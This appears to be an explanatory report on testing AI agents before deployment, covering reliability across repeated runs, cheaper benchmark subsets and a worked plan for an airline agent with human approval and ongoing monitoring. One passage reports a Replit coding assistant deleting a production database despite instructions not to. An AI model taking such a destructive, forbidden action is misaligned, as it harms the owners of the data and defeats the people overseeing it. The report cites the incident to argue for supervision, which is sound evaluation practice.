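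GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, was tested with web search on 27 GAIA Level 1 questions. In a single run the agent passed 17 questions, or 63%. After repeated runs, its estimated success rate was 54%, and the most likely number of questions it could answer dependably was six. Kher and colleagues conclude that a single run overstates reliability. The drop from 63% to 54% could easily be luck, since one run of 27 questions can score well above or below the agent's true rate. The contrast between 17 and six is more useful, though the two numbers measure different things, because it shows that an agent can pass many questions in one run and still be dependable on very few of them.

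On the two agent benchmarks in the study, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than going through the tasks in turn. On GAIA it still needed about eight runs per question, instead of 14, to get the count of dependable questions right to within half a question on average. It saved almost no runs on a test of harmful requests where the model nearly always behaved the same way. The method also treats the task list as fixed, so the airline could use it to find out which of its regression tasks the agent handles dependably, but not to estimate the failure rate on new requests.

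### Running only part of a benchmark

A pilot can also save money by leaving out tasks that don't distinguish between agents. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, has no effect on their ranking. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts GAIA from 165 questions to 82 and τ-bench's airline set from 50 tasks to 28.

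Agents ranked in nearly the same order on the selected tasks as on the full benchmark. When the tasks were chosen using one set of scaffolds and the agents were tested with another, the rank correlation was 0.93 for GAIA and 0.96 for τ-bench. Some agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks are part of the full score. On GAIA, random subsets of the same size did almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.95 for the selected questions. Selection mattered more on τ-bench, where the selected tasks had a correlation of 0.94, while random subsets averaged 0.86 and the worst had 0.71.

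Predicting the actual score was harder. The best method on each benchmark explained, on average, 90% of the variation in full scores for agents like those already tested and 65% for agents in an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga therefore advises against the method when an evaluator needs an absolute score, as the airline does. The method also requires results from at least five to ten earlier agents on every task, and the airline has none for tasks it has just written. The typical saving was $70 per agent on GAIA and $10 on τ-bench, so the method is mainly worthwhile for leaderboards that test many agents.

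### A plan for the airline

The airline first writes down the decision it has to make, which is whether the agent may handle cancellations and rebookings from March, with an employee approving every change. Management decides this isn't worth doing if the agent succeeds on fewer than 70% of requests. It also defines a serious error as a wrong change to a booking or payment, and won't start if the rate of such errors could plausibly be 3% or more. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat safety as a separate hard limit.

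The staff keep the old 20 tasks for development. For the final test, they draw 300 requests from the records, in the same proportions as customers make them, and add 60 rare but risky ones, which they report separately. The agent has to complete at least 226 of the 300 and make no more than three serious errors. They chose 226 because the Wilson interval then starts just above 70%. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 3% would stay within the error limit only 2% of the time. However, a good agent with a true rate of 1% would still exceed it about a third of the time, and the airline would need a longer test to make that less likely.

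With four extra runs on 50 of the tasks, the main test takes 500 runs, or about $300 at τ-bench's 2024 prices. Staff time costs far more. At GAIA's two hours per question, 300 tasks would take 600 hours to prepare, though records of how employees resolved each request should shorten the work. If that is too much, the airline can run a smaller test and accept a weaker conclusion, for example by starting with cancellations only.

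If the agent passes, it starts work under supervision. Rabanser and colleagues list deployed systems that failed after their developers had judged them capable, including an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The airline's agent therefore cannot change anything without an employee's approval. The software stores each of the agent's proposals before the employee sees it. A second employee handles a sample of the same requests without seeing the proposals, to check how many errors the first employee misses.

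Supervised use soon provides more evidence than a pilot. The airline could let the agent handle cancellations alone once reviewers had checked 1,000 of its proposed cancellations and found at most one serious error. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.5% would meet that standard only 4% of the time. Rebookings would stay under supervision until the agent met the same standard on them.

Monitoring continues after that. Anthropic notes that monitoring shows how real users behave, but it detects problems only after they have reached users, and there is no answer key to grade against. Staff therefore review 50 random conversations a week and restore the approval step if they find four or more serious errors within four weeks. In any four-week period, this rule has about an 85% chance of catching a rise in the serious error rate from 0.5% to 3%, and about a 2% chance of a false alarm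 if the rate stays at 0.5%. Staff rerun the regression tasks as soon as there is a new model version, tool or refund policy, and a major change also requires a new test with fresh requests.

### What the report must state

Whoever approves the agent should find the following in the pilot's report:

- the decision, and the results that management agreed in advance would lead to a yes or a no
- the exact model version, scaffold, tools and settings, with the dates of the runs
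- where the tasks came from, how staff selected them and which kinds of request are missing
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, and how the score treats crashed or timed-out runs
- the success rate with its confidence interval, and whether the interval covers new requests or only the listed tasks
- how many prompts, models and scaffolds the team tried, and whether the final tasks were new to all of them
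- the serious errors, counted separately and described one by one
- how often repeated runs of the same task disagreed
- who or what played the customer, who checked the answer keys and what an agent that does nothing would have scored
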